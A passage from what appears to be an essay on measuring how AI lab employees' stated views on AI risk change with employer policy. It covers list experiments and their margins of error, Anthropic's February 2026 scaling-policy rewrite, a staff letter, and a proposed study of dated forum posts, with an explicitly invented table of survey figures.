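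1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.20

The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Halving the margin to 10 points would take more than 1,500 people, about 770 per list, which is more than most labs could supply. At an organization with 30 staff, as MIRI had in 2020, the margin would be more than 70 points either way, too wide for the experiment to be useful.

It can help somewhat to include pairs of harmless statements that few people would accept together, such as preferring to work early in the morning and preferring to work late at night, because most people's counts will then be similar. Cutting the standard deviation of the counts from 1 to 0.6 lowers the margin of error with 200 people per list to about 12 points. These pairs also make it less likely that someone will agree with every statement on the long list, which would reveal her answer.

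A list experiment can show that people are hiding a view, but not how they came to hold it. It would be most useful if repeated, for example with recruits when they join and again a year later, or before and after a lab changes its strategy.

### Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic changed an important part of its strategy in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. People who had joined under the old policy now worked for a company that no longer promised to pause even if others carried on.

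Jared Kaplan defended the change by arguing that one company's promises made little sense while others raced ahead. This may have been a response to evidence, since Anthropic could have learned that its rivals were moving faster than it had expected or would never match its pledge. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so it could have made the same argument then. Any statements Kaplan and his colleagues made in 2025 about when the pledge should lapse would help show which explanation fits.

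Some Anthropic employees used similar reasoning five months later, when they signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Saul Reynolds-Haertle wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does", in a comment that akrolsmir copied. Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose employer hadn't been through Anthropic's rewrite, made almost the same point, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The argument was evidently common at both companies, so Reynolds-Haertle may have believed it long before February rather than adopting it from his company's new position.

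Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, wrote that the risks of AI were "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone" and called for binding regulation. Watching her company withdraw a voluntary commitment might have convinced her of this, or she might always have thought so, but her comment doesn't mention the policy.

Joe Carlsmith, another Anthropic employee, referred readers of the letter to an essay on restraining AI development that he published on 19 March, less than a month after the new policy took effect. An essay is much better material than a two-line comment, but a reader would still need to compare it with what he wrote on the subject before February.

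Departures don't show which explanation is right either. If people had joined because of the pledge, we would expect some of them to leave when it ended. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic that month, but in his letter he didn't name any decision he objected to. Jacob Coxon joined around May, after the pledge ended, and was still attracted partly by Anthropic's reputation for safety.

A full study of the rewrite would need the same staff's public and private views from before and after February, and the views of similar people at other labs. The hypothetical percentages below are for people who said yes when asked whether a lab without adequate safeguards should pause even if its rivals don't.

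| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, named | 60 | 35 | −25 |
| Other labs, named | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Anthropic, anonymous | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Other labs, anonymous | 40 | 30 | −10 |

The change at the other labs shows how much opinion at Anthropic would have moved without the rewrite. Subtracting it from Anthropic's change leaves a fall of 15 points in answers given under people's names and 5 points in anonymous ones. In this invented example, about a third of the effect was a real change of belief, and the rest was a change in what people said publicly. If each percentage came from a different group of 200 people, the margin of error on the 15-point fall would be about 13 points. Surveying the same people both times would reduce it.

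The researchers would also have to record when each person first heard about the change. Staff who helped write the new policy had presumably accepted its reasoning months earlier, and might have persuaded colleagues before any announcement. Recruits like Coxon would have to be analysed separately, because someone who never worked under the pledge can't have changed her mind to suit its removal.

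Nobody can go back and ask Anthropic's staff what they thought in January 2026. A survey already running then would have recorded the change, which is a good reason to start one before the next reversal.

### A study that three people could do

The cheapest study would use what researchers have already written. Many people who work on AI safety publish dated posts under their own names on forums such as LessWrong, and a good number of them have changed employers. One could pick 60 who moved between labs, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, and collect what they wrote about risk in the two years before and the two years after the move.

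Someone would then remove names, dates and mentions of employers from the passages, so that two other people could rate them without knowing who wrote them or when. Each would rate how likely the writer thinks a catastrophe is and whether the writer thinks a careful company should build frontier models. A jump in the catastrophe ratings in the month the writer changes employers would suggest a rule about what employees can say, or new evidence. If those ratings begin to change earlier, the writer probably moved because she had changed her mind.

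Collecting and cleaning the posts might take six hours for each of the 60 people, or 360 hours in total. If there were 20 passages per person and two raters each spent five minutes on every passage, the rating would take another 200 hours. Three people could finish in about five weeks without needing permission from any lab.

Dated records can correct the impression a resignation leaves. Coxon's name is on akrolsmir's copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list from 28 July 2026, six weeks before he announced that he had left Anthropic. David Robinson's name is on it too, although he didn't resign from OpenAI until October and had seemed to change his position within a month. Robinson was willing to say publicly in July that the world should be able to slow AI down. This makes his later essay look less sudden, though it isn't evidence of dissent, since OpenAI had also endorsed the letter.

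The study would most likely fail because people stop posting when they join a lab. Perhaps 25 of the 60 would have written enough both before and after the move, and they would tend to be people whose employers restrict them least or whose views cause no trouble. The other 35 might have gone quiet because of a speech rule, because they were busy, or because the subject no longer worried them. The three researchers could phone them to ask why, but anyone still under a speech rule might not be free to say so.
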